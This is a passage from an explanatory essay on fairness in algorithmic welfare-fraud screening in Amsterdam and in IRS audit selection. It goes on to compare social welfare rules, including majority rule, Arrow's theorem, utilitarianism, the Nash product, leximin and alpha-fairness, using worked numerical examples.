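In the weighted data, half of each group merited investigation, so nationality no longer predicts the label. A feature that was useful only because it was more common among non-Western applicants therefore loses its influence on the score. The designers need applicants' nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use them.

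In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that merited scrutiny. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

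Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. This makes sense because reweighting lowers the scores of many applicants with a migration background, so only the most suspicious of them stay above the threshold. Flags on these applicants were already more accurate than flags on Dutch applicants, and reweighting makes them even more accurate.

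But Lighthouse Reports overstates this trade-off when it says that, if base rates differ, reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. The impossibility results show that the gaps cannot all be zero, but not that narrowing one must widen another.

Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled 22.5 percent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The table shows the non-Dutch figure minus the Dutch figure, in percentage points.

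| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 |

Three gaps shrink and the fourth stays the same, but this would still be a bad policy. It would treat people with identical scores differently because of their nationality, and the model would catch only 46 percent of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation, down from 59 percent. The policy would also slightly widen a gap not shown in the table. Among the applications the model let through, the proportion that merited investigation would rise from 52 to 55 percent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 40 percent for Dutch applicants.

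Better data could narrow several gaps without widening others, so a city that sees one gap grow as it closes another should try improving its data first.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Unlike in the earlier test, being flagged had consequences for the applicants. The bias reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and investigations were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

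The extra investigations arose because more than half of the files in the training data had merited investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The difference between men and women may be partly due to chance. Suppose, to use invented counts, that the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a 22 percent difference. Even if the model treated both sexes identically, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags, but a pilot of this size may be too small to distinguish bias from chance.

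The city's own evaluation was more favorable to the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding. If the city investigates more people and is right about the same proportion of them, false positives must rise. One reason to trust Lighthouse Reports' account more is that it had the counts for each group, though the city could not fully reproduce its own data when it reran parts of the analysis.

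In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for about another year. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping the pilot returned applicants to the caseworkers, whose errors the city had already found to fall more often on women and Dutch nationals. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, the city says it guards against human bias by having a second employee check each decision and by offering staff a course on working without prejudice. Neither precaution shows whether errors still fall more often on those groups.

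### What benefit recipients said

The city consulted the people it planned to screen. The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021 and answered its questions at further meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected that:

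- treating features such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory;
- only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, which did not justify processing everyone's personal data in this way;
- the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city acted on the first objection. It removed age and some other variables from the model and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it went ahead with the pilot. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the model from the start. She also agreed that the existing process discriminated, which she said the council had always maintained.

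De Koning's explanation does not address what the council was asking. The council's second objection was about how the city treats applicants compared with everyone else, and equal error rates among applicants could not have resolved it.

Elected politicians had little say either. The city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide. Council members endorsed the decision to stop only after Groot Wassink had made it.

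In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. In the official gazette, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city promised to consult organisations that represent recipients while it prepared a replacement. The gazette does not mention Smart Check.

### Changing the target: American tax audits

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied. That would change the target, which is what a model predicts. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows how much the target can matter. It examined about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

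The IRS does not record race, so the researchers had to estimate it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used Bayes' rule:

**P(Black | names and place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)**

They calculated the same product for non-Black people and scaled the two results to add up to 1. About 12 percent of Americans are Black, so the odds that a taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. Suppose her first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, her surname is three times as common, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 2, 3 and 2 gives 144 to 88, or a probability of about 62 percent. The method assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. This is probably not quite true, but the researchers got similar results from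 neighbourhood alone.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first splits each return between the groups, so the taxpayer above counts as 0.62 of a Black taxpayer and 0.38 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same names and neighbourhoods. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. This overstates the gap if audit rates also rise with that probability among people of the same race. Voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their race, indicated that both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

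The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers. But even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit. The IRS conducts almost all of these audits by post, and in about two-thirds of them it withholds the refund until the audit is over.

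To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. These show what the IRS would find among people it does not normally audit, which Amsterdam's files could not. They simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 percent of EITC claimants, the share the IRS actually audited. The simulations ranked claimants by overclaimed credits alone or by all underreported tax, using either a model's predictions or the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance.

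| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

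Whether Black or non-Black taxpayers are audited at a higher rate depends on whether the algorithm targets overclaimed credits or underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often involve children whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this mistake is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. The largest amounts of underreported tax come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. These owners are disproportionately non-Black.

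The IRS keeps its exact algorithm confidential, but official documents describe its main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. The simulation with that target also produces almost the same racial gap as the real audits.

An agency can rank people by how much they probably owe or by how likely they are to have made any error above a small amount, such as $100. This choice mattered less and does not explain the gap, because ranking by likelihood increased the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others for total underreporting but reduced it for overclaimed credits.

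Prediction errors explain some of what remains. Selecting people by their true credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the taxpayer, and the father's details were missing for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns, compared with 37 percent of others. This makes valid claims by Black fathers harder to verify. When the researchers removed six features strongly linked to race from their own model, it found about as much underreporting with a much smaller gap. An agency could therefore reduce the disparity somewhat without changing its target.

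### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the general findings and that it had begun changing how it selected EITC cases. It also promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. An advisory subcommittee's letter to the Treasury Department (2024) describes further changes. The IRS adjusted how it uses information about where children live and began two pilots of other selection methods. It also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a pool whose makeup changes during the tax season, and now picks the most productive cases as they come in.

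Most of these steps reduce the number of credit audits or improve the predictions. They fall short of the full change of target that the researchers simulated, which would need different staff. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax collected would far exceed the extra cost, but only if the agency has enough skilled auditors.

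The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Meanwhile, the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). Both developments make cheap postal audits of credit claimants more tempting. In September 2026, audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026). That pattern is by income, so it doesn't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

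### The value judgements behind the repairs

Reweighting is meant to keep the model from learning the difference between groups in the training data. This is easy to defend if the difference came from biased investigations. If the difference was real, the city was deliberately giving up some accuracy to make the burden more equal, which may also be right but needs a different defence. The city also had to decide which groups to protect, and parents lost out because nobody had included them.

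Changing the target assumes that a dollar of hidden business income matters as much as a dollar of wrongly claimed credit, although it looks more neutral because it seems only to ask the agency to find more unpaid tax. Someone who thinks the state must above all prevent improper payments could reject that assumption. So could someone who thinks it worse to take a dollar from a poor family than from a business owner, and who would therefore move audits away from the poor even if this raised no extra money. In practice, moving audits away from the poor may also raise more money. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

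Selecting audits by predicted total underreporting would not equalize audit rates either. Non-Black claimants would be audited almost four times as often as Black claimants. Anyone who objected to the original gap only because the rates were unequal should object to this one too. If the new gap is acceptable because these taxpayers hide more money, its defenders have to explain why larger credit overclaims did not justify the original one.

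### What a live trial can add

An agency can discover some problems before its model affects anyone. Amsterdam could have kept running Smart Check on new applications while caseworkers ignored the scores, and investigators could have checked a random sample of the applicants it did not flag. That would probably have exposed the low threshold and, with enough cases, the reversed bias. One moral objection to random checks is that they put people under investigation whom nobody suspects.

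Other effects appear only when the decisions are real. Staff may trust a score too much or learn to ignore it, and people entitled to help may stop applying for fear of investigation. The IRS generally disallows a credit when the taxpayer does not answer its letter. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and that silence does not necessarily mean the claim was wrong. If an agency records these cases as errors and trains its next model on them, the model will learn to select people who don't answer letters.

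## Majority rule, total welfare and priority to the worst-off

Amsterdam and the IRS both had to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Social choice theory studies general rules for such decisions. Some rules start from people's votes or preferences, and others start from utility, a number for how well a person fares under a decision. A rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes is called a social welfare function.

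Suppose a town has five adults, and only two of them, Rosa and Tom, ever claim benefits. Policy A screens claims strictly and keeps taxes low. Policy B raises taxes a little to pay for support that greatly improves Rosa's life but helps Tom less. Policy C taxes and spends more, until all five are equally well off. The utilities are invented.

| | Three non-claimants | Rosa | Tom | Total | Lowest |
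|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Policy B | 5, 5, 5 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Policy C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

The next table applies six rules to the town, writing u₁ to u₅ for the five utilities.

| Rule | The best policy has | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | More votes than each rival | A, B, C |
| Utilitarian rule | The largest u₁ + u₂ + … + u₅ | B (27), A (22), C (20) |
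| Prioritarianism (one version) | The largest √u₁ + √u₂ + … + √u₅ | B (11.4), A (10.2), C (10) |
| Nash product | The largest u₁ × u₂ × … × u₅ | B (3,375), C (1,024), A (864) |
| Maximin | The largest minimum | C (4), B (3), A (2) |
| Leximin | The largest minimum, with ties broken by the next worst-off person, and so on | C, B, A |

Only majority rule puts A first. The worst-off person has 2 under A and 3 under B. The totals for the worst-off two are 4 and 8, for the worst-off three 10 and 13, for the worst-off four 16 and 18, and for all five 22 and 27. B's total is higher in every case, so B beats A under any rule that adds up utilities, with or without extra weight for the worse-off. People who disagree about distribution can still disagree about B and C, but they have no reason to choose A.

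### Majority rule

To apply majority rule, the town needs to know only which of two policies each person prefers. If all five vote for whichever policy makes them better off, A beats each of the others by three votes to two, and B beats C by four to one.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes them:

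- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: extra votes never hurt an option, and they break a tie in its favour.

Suppose there are five voters and an option can win or tie with two votes. By positive responsiveness, it would then win with three. But if two votes are enough to win or tie, the opposing three can at best tie, and by neutrality this holds whichever option has the three votes. These results contradict each other, so three votes must always win.

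People who reject majority rule can use May's theorem to identify which condition they have to give up. Giving claimants extra votes violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority before an agency may investigate more people violates neutrality, much as the presumption of innocence does in a jury room, and some people will think the violation is justified.

Another argument for majority rule is that voting can be a way of finding the truth. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge a factual question independently, and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time. Voting might therefore help a town decide whether a model catches more fraud than caseworkers do. It helps much less if everyone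 gets their beliefs about fraud from the same news reports. And if each voter is wrong more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Majority rule also produces the largest total utility when everyone has the same amount at stake. Between A and C, each person stands to gain or lose 2, so the majority's choice, A, also has the larger total. Between A and B, the three non-claimants and Tom each have 1 at stake, but Rosa has 7. The majority still chooses A, so the non-claimants gain 3 units in total while Tom and Rosa lose 8. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that weighting votes by people's stakes would always produce the largest total.

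Majority rule is workable because it ignores Rosa's 7, though ignoring it also looks like a serious fault. An official cannot learn that number from a form, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its stake. Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, adds that accepting a majority's decision recognises that other people are free and different from oneself. He also thinks people should express their own interests when they vote, because otherwise nobody will know whether a policy is serving them.

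These replies support giving everyone one vote, but they do not show that A is a good outcome.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three or more options, majority rule may not give an answer at all. Suppose a town can spend its savings on childcare, debt advice or home repairs, and three equally large groups rank these as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Childcare | Debt advice | Home repairs |
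| Group 2 | Debt advice | Home repairs | Childcare |
| Group 3 | Home repairs | Childcare | Debt advice |

Two-thirds of the town prefer childcare to debt advice, two-thirds prefer debt advice to home repairs, and two-thirds prefer home repairs to childcare. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so the official who sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

Cycles are less of a worry when the options lie on a line, like the possible thresholds for a fraud score. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that no cycle can occur if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes other points less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

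Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority rule. He considered every method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and proved that none meets these five conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
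- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Voting on each pair of options fails only the second condition. The Borda count avoids cycles but fails the fourth condition. It gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. In the five-person town, the non-claimants rank the policies A, B, C, Rosa ranks them B, C, A, and Tom ranks them C, B, A. A and B tie on 11 points, and C gets 8. If Tom moved B above C, B would win with 12 points, even though nobody would have changed their mind about A and B. Tom prefers B to A, so he has a reason to lie about his ranking.

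The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, others think the theorem sets no important limit on social decisions, because nobody can reasonably demand that a procedure meet all five conditions. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information to show which policy is best, a lesson that matters more for public agencies.

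The five-person town illustrates this. If policy A gave each non-claimant a utility of 16 instead of 6, nobody's ranking would change. But the total under A would rise from 22 to 52, so anyone who cares about the total would have to switch from B to A. A method that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds even if the agency knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as it cannot compare one person's utility with another's. If it can, some rules meet Arrow's conditions. The encyclopedia's entry on social choice shows which comparisons each rule needs. The last row of the table follows from arithmetic, since doubling all of Rosa's utilities would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged.

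| What the agency can compare | Example | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Different people's levels of utility | Tom fares worse than Rosa under B | Maximin, leximin |
| Different people's gains and losses | Rosa gains seven times as much as Tom from replacing A with B | Utilitarian rule |
| Different people's utilities as ratios, on one scale with a meaningful zero | Rosa fares three times as well as Tom under B | Prioritarianism |
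| One person's utilities as ratios | Tom fares twice as well under C as under A | Nash product |

Economists have often doubted that comparing different people's utility means anything. Arrow argues that the only evidence about a person's utility is what that person chooses, and choices show how someone ranks the options but not how much utility each one gives them. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If he had Rosa's biology and her life history, he would presumably have her preferences too. So when he compares his utility with hers, he is comparing his present utility with the utility he would have in her place. He admits that people often get these comparisons wrong, but points out that they make them whenever they decide which friend needs their help more.

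An agency might try to avoid comparing utilities by comparing incomes instead. Arrow gives the example of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year, in 1973 prices, to be as safe from bleeding as other people. He is worse off than a healthy person with the same income. If the agency counts health as well as income, it has to decide how to weigh one against the other, which is about as hard as comparing utilities.

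Benefit agencies already make rough comparisons between people, since a means test assumes that those with less money generally need help more. It is often easier to compare how well off people are than how much they would gain from help. An official can be confident that a family facing eviction is worse off than one with savings without knowing whether a €500 payment would help the first family twice as much or ten times as much.

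### The utilitarian rule

Harsanyi also gives a well-known argument for maximising total utility. He says that a preference between policies is a moral judgement only if the person holding it sets aside their own position. Suppose you must choose a policy for the town without knowing which of the five people you will be, with an equal chance of being each. Your expected utility is 4.4 under A, 5.4 under B and 4 under C, so you should choose B. In general, you should choose the policy with the highest average utility, which is also the one with the highest total if the number of people is fixed.

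The problem with the utilitarian rule is that the total does not depend on who gets what. If a variant of policy B gave Rosa 13 and left Tom with 0, the total would be 28, and the rule would rank it above the original.

Utilitarians can reply that this happens less often than it seems. The numbers stand for utility, not money, and money usually does more for people who have little of it. Arrow notes that if everyone gets utility from money in the same way, the utilitarian rule favours radically equalising incomes, up to the point where high taxes discourage work. This reply works well for cash benefits but fails for people who need a lot of help and gain little from it, such as a severely disabled person for whom expensive care brings only slight relief. Under the utilitarian rule, the money will often go to others, and some people think justice requires protecting her in exactly these cases.

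### The Nash product

Multiplying utilities, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, gives some protection to people who have little. Raising Tom from 2 to 3 increases the product by half, while raising a non-claimant from 5 to 6 increases it by only a fifth.

When people share a budget, maximizing the product of their utilities, known as the Nash product, has the attractive property of giving each person, in effect, control of an equal share. *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice* (Shah and Micha, 2024) gives an example that applies equally well to public spending. Two people benefit only from childcare, and a third benefits only from transport. The utilitarian rule spends everything on childcare, and maximin splits the budget equally between the two services. If x is the fraction spent on childcare, the Nash product is x × x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is two-thirds, equivalent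 to each person directing a third of the budget to the service they use.

More generally, consider goods that can be split in any proportion, where each person's utility adds up over the goods. Under the division with the largest product of utilities, nobody would prefer someone else's share, and no group could make all its members better off by taking its proportional part of the goods and dividing it among them.

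The product's weakness is that its ranking of policies depends on where zero is set. In the town, C has a larger product than A (1,024 against 864). Adding 2 to every utility would give A the larger product (8,192 against 7,776), although all the differences between people and policies would stay the same. If one person's utility is 0 under every policy, every product is 0 and all the policies tie.

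One reply is to define zero as what each person would get under a default policy, so that the numbers measure gains. Shah and Micha describe work by Jackie Baek and Vivek Farias that does this for groups of people. But this method doesn't correct for an unfair default. If a parent's benefit was wrongly stopped under the default policy, restoring part of it will count as a gain.

### Prioritarianism

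Prioritarians apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's utility and then add up the results. A gain then matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh it. The general formula in the encyclopedia is u₁ʳ + u₂ʳ + … + uₙʳ, where r lies between 0 and 1.

Prioritarianism avoids a problem with valuing equality alone. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model does better on a measure of inequality, although the second leaves four people better off and the fifth only 0.02 worse off. The first also does better under maximin. A prioritarian can count the inequality against the second model and still prefer it.

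However, prioritarianism can conflict with what is best for a single person. Suppose only Tom is affected, and he can have either a certain utility of 4.5 or an equal chance of 9 and 1. He chooses the gamble because its expected utility is higher, at 5. A prioritarian agency that ranks options by the expected square root of utility would overrule him, because the gamble scores 2 (the average of √9 and √1) and the certain option scores about 2.12 (√4.5).

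Some prioritarians would apply the function to people's expected utilities instead, which lets Tom gamble. But then the agency gives no extra weight to Tom if he loses. Others accept the conflict and say that public policy should be judged by how people's lives actually turn out. Their view is easier to accept when the agency imposes a risk, as it does by screening claims, than when Tom chooses it himself.

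### Maximin, leximin and Hammond's equity axiom

Maximin compares policies only by their lowest utility, so it ranks policy C equal to one that gives Tom 4 and everyone else 9. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1976 how to derive leximin from a principle about two people. Suppose a change affects only two people, and one is worse off than the other both before and after it. Under Hammond's equity axiom, if the worse-off person gains and the other loses, the result is at least as good as what came before, whatever the sizes of the gain and loss. Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies this axiom, treats everyone alike, and counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses.

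The table shows how this forces the town to choose C over B. Each numbered step gives Tom 0.2 and takes more than that from one other person, who is still better off than he is.

| | Three non-claimants | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 5, 5, 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Step 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Step 2 | 3.9, 5, 5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Step 3 | 3.9, 3.9, 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Step 4 | 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
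| Policy C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

The axiom implies that the result of each of the four steps is at least as good as the one before. Policy C is better for everyone than the result of step 4, so C must be better than B. Anyone who finds this conclusion too extreme can already object to step 1, which takes 5.1 from Rosa to give Tom 0.2. Hammond's axiom rules out any comparison of what two people gain and lose, even though it seems to require only modest fairness between them.

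Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers reached leximin in 1977 from a much weaker idea of equity. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state the result for three or more people. It makes these assumptions:

- The ranking treats everyone alike.
- It counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it.
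- The agency can compare people's levels of utility but not the sizes of their gains and losses.
- In at least one conflict between a better-off and a worse-off person, the better-off person does not strictly get their way.

The fourth assumption matters most, because an agency that cannot tell large gains from small ones has to resolve every conflict between a better-off and a worse-off person in the same way. The fifth assumption determines which of the two it must favor.

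This argument for leximin is persuasive when officials know who is worse off but have no idea who would gain more, but not when they have some idea. Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that if the agency can compare gains and losses as well as levels, the other assumptions allow either leximin or a rule that follows total utility whenever the totals differ. The choice between them depends largely on whether a tiny change in someone's utility may completely reverse the ranking. Leximin allows such reversals, so ruling them out leaves only the utilitarian rule.

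### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls reached a conclusion close to leximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, he imagines people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their social position and talents. But his choosers do not assume they are equally likely to be anyone, because they have no evidence for any probabilities. With their whole lives at stake, they protect themselves against the worst outcome. Rawls concludes that inequalities are just only if they improve the position of the least advantaged, which he calls the difference principle. He applies it to goods such as income and wealth instead of utility, and he gives basic liberties precedence over it.

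Harsanyi thinks maximin is an absurd way to deal with uncertainty. Suppose you have a poor job in New York and can get an excellent one in Chicago, but you have to fly there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York however safe the plane is, and for the same reason you should never cross a street.

He adds that people who refuse to use probabilities still act as if they had chosen some. Someone who plans for the worst case behaves as though it were almost certain. In the five-person town, suppose you have some probability of being Tom, with the rest split equally among the other four people. Policy C has a higher expected utility than B only if your probability of being Tom is above two-thirds, whereas an equal chance of being anyone in the town would make it one-fifth.

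*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes the veil of ignorance as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides which person in it the designer will become. If the opponent can choose freely, the designer should use maximin. If the opponent must give everyone equal chances, the designer should maximise average utility. The opponent's freedom can also be limited to a lesser degree. In the town, B is still the better choice if the opponent can give nobody more than a 40 percent chance, but C is better if the limit is 60 percent. Maximin makes sense against a hostile opponent, but Harsanyi can reasonably ask why people choosing principles of justice should assume they face one.

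The more serious objection to maximin is that it implies, as Arrow puts it, that any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who remain better off. Suppose a fourth policy gave the three non-claimants and Rosa 900 each and Tom 3.99. Maximin would still require C, which leaves each of those four people 896 worse off and Tom 0.01 better off. Arrow imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive with little satisfaction and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Harsanyi describes a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would restore the otherwise healthy patient to full health, or give the patient who is dying of cancer a few more months. He says the difference principle would require giving it to the patient with cancer.

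Rawls replied that such conflicts would not arise in practice, because in a just society improving the prospects of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Arrow finds this clearly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on the rich. He adds that if it were true, maximin and the utilitarian rule would recommend the same policies.

Rawls also said that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions, not for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi answers that a health service has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most ill, and its decision can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He is right that making an example larger does not remove the conflict. But Rawls's theory is about the basic structure of society, so a public official cannot simply cite it as a reason to set a fraud threshold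 at the level that is best for the worst-off claimant.

Another of Rawls's replies avoids the dispute over probability. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) argues that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that the reasons for the first do not depend on the second. He later based the difference principle on reciprocity. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) explains that this argument asks whether everyone gains from departing from an equal division of income and wealth. The argument starts from equality rather than from the existing distribution because earlier injustices have given some people more bargaining power than others.

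If we treat policy C as the equal division, moving to B makes four people better off and Tom worse off, and he can ask why he should lose so that they can gain. He would not have this complaint under a policy that gave the non-claimants 5 each, Rosa 9 and Tom 4.5. Tom's complaint seems to me a better argument for priority to the worst-off than the argument from uncertainty, though it still does not explain why his loss of 1 should count for more than Rosa's gain of 5.

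Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about ideals rather than about the technical question of how to make decisions. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. If that is right, a town cannot use the veil of ignorance to choose between these ideals, because it has to choose one before it can describe what happens behind the veil.

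### Alpha-fairness

The rules that work from utilities are less separate than they look. One formula, known as alpha-fairness, connects them. For a number α of 0 or more, it ranks policies by the sum over all n people of

**uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or ln uᵢ if α = 1**

When α is 0, this is total utility. When α is 1, it is a sum of logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product. Values between 0 and 1 give the prioritarian formula with r = 1 − α, and values above 1 give still more priority to the worse-off. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

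Heidari and colleagues list conditions that lead to this family, though they number its members differently. The ranking must change continuously with people's utilities, favour a change that benefits everyone, and treat everyone alike. It must not depend on people whose utilities stay the same or on the unit of measurement. If a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person must also count as an improvement, α has to be above 0, but the conditions don't narrow it further.

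To make the results comparable, the table shows each policy's score as the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. For C this is always 4. The last column shows the weight of a small gain to someone with half as much utility as another person, relative to the same gain to that other person. This weight is 2 to the power of α.

| α | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best policy | Weight at half the utility |
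|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 4.40 | 5.40 | 4 | B | 1 |
| 0.5 (square roots) | 4.14 | 5.24 | 4 | B | 1.4 |
| 1 (Nash) | 3.87 | 5.08 | 4 | B | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.79 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.12 | 4 | B | 32 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 3.97 | 4 | C | 64 |
| No limit (maximin) | 2 | 3 | 4 | C | No limit |

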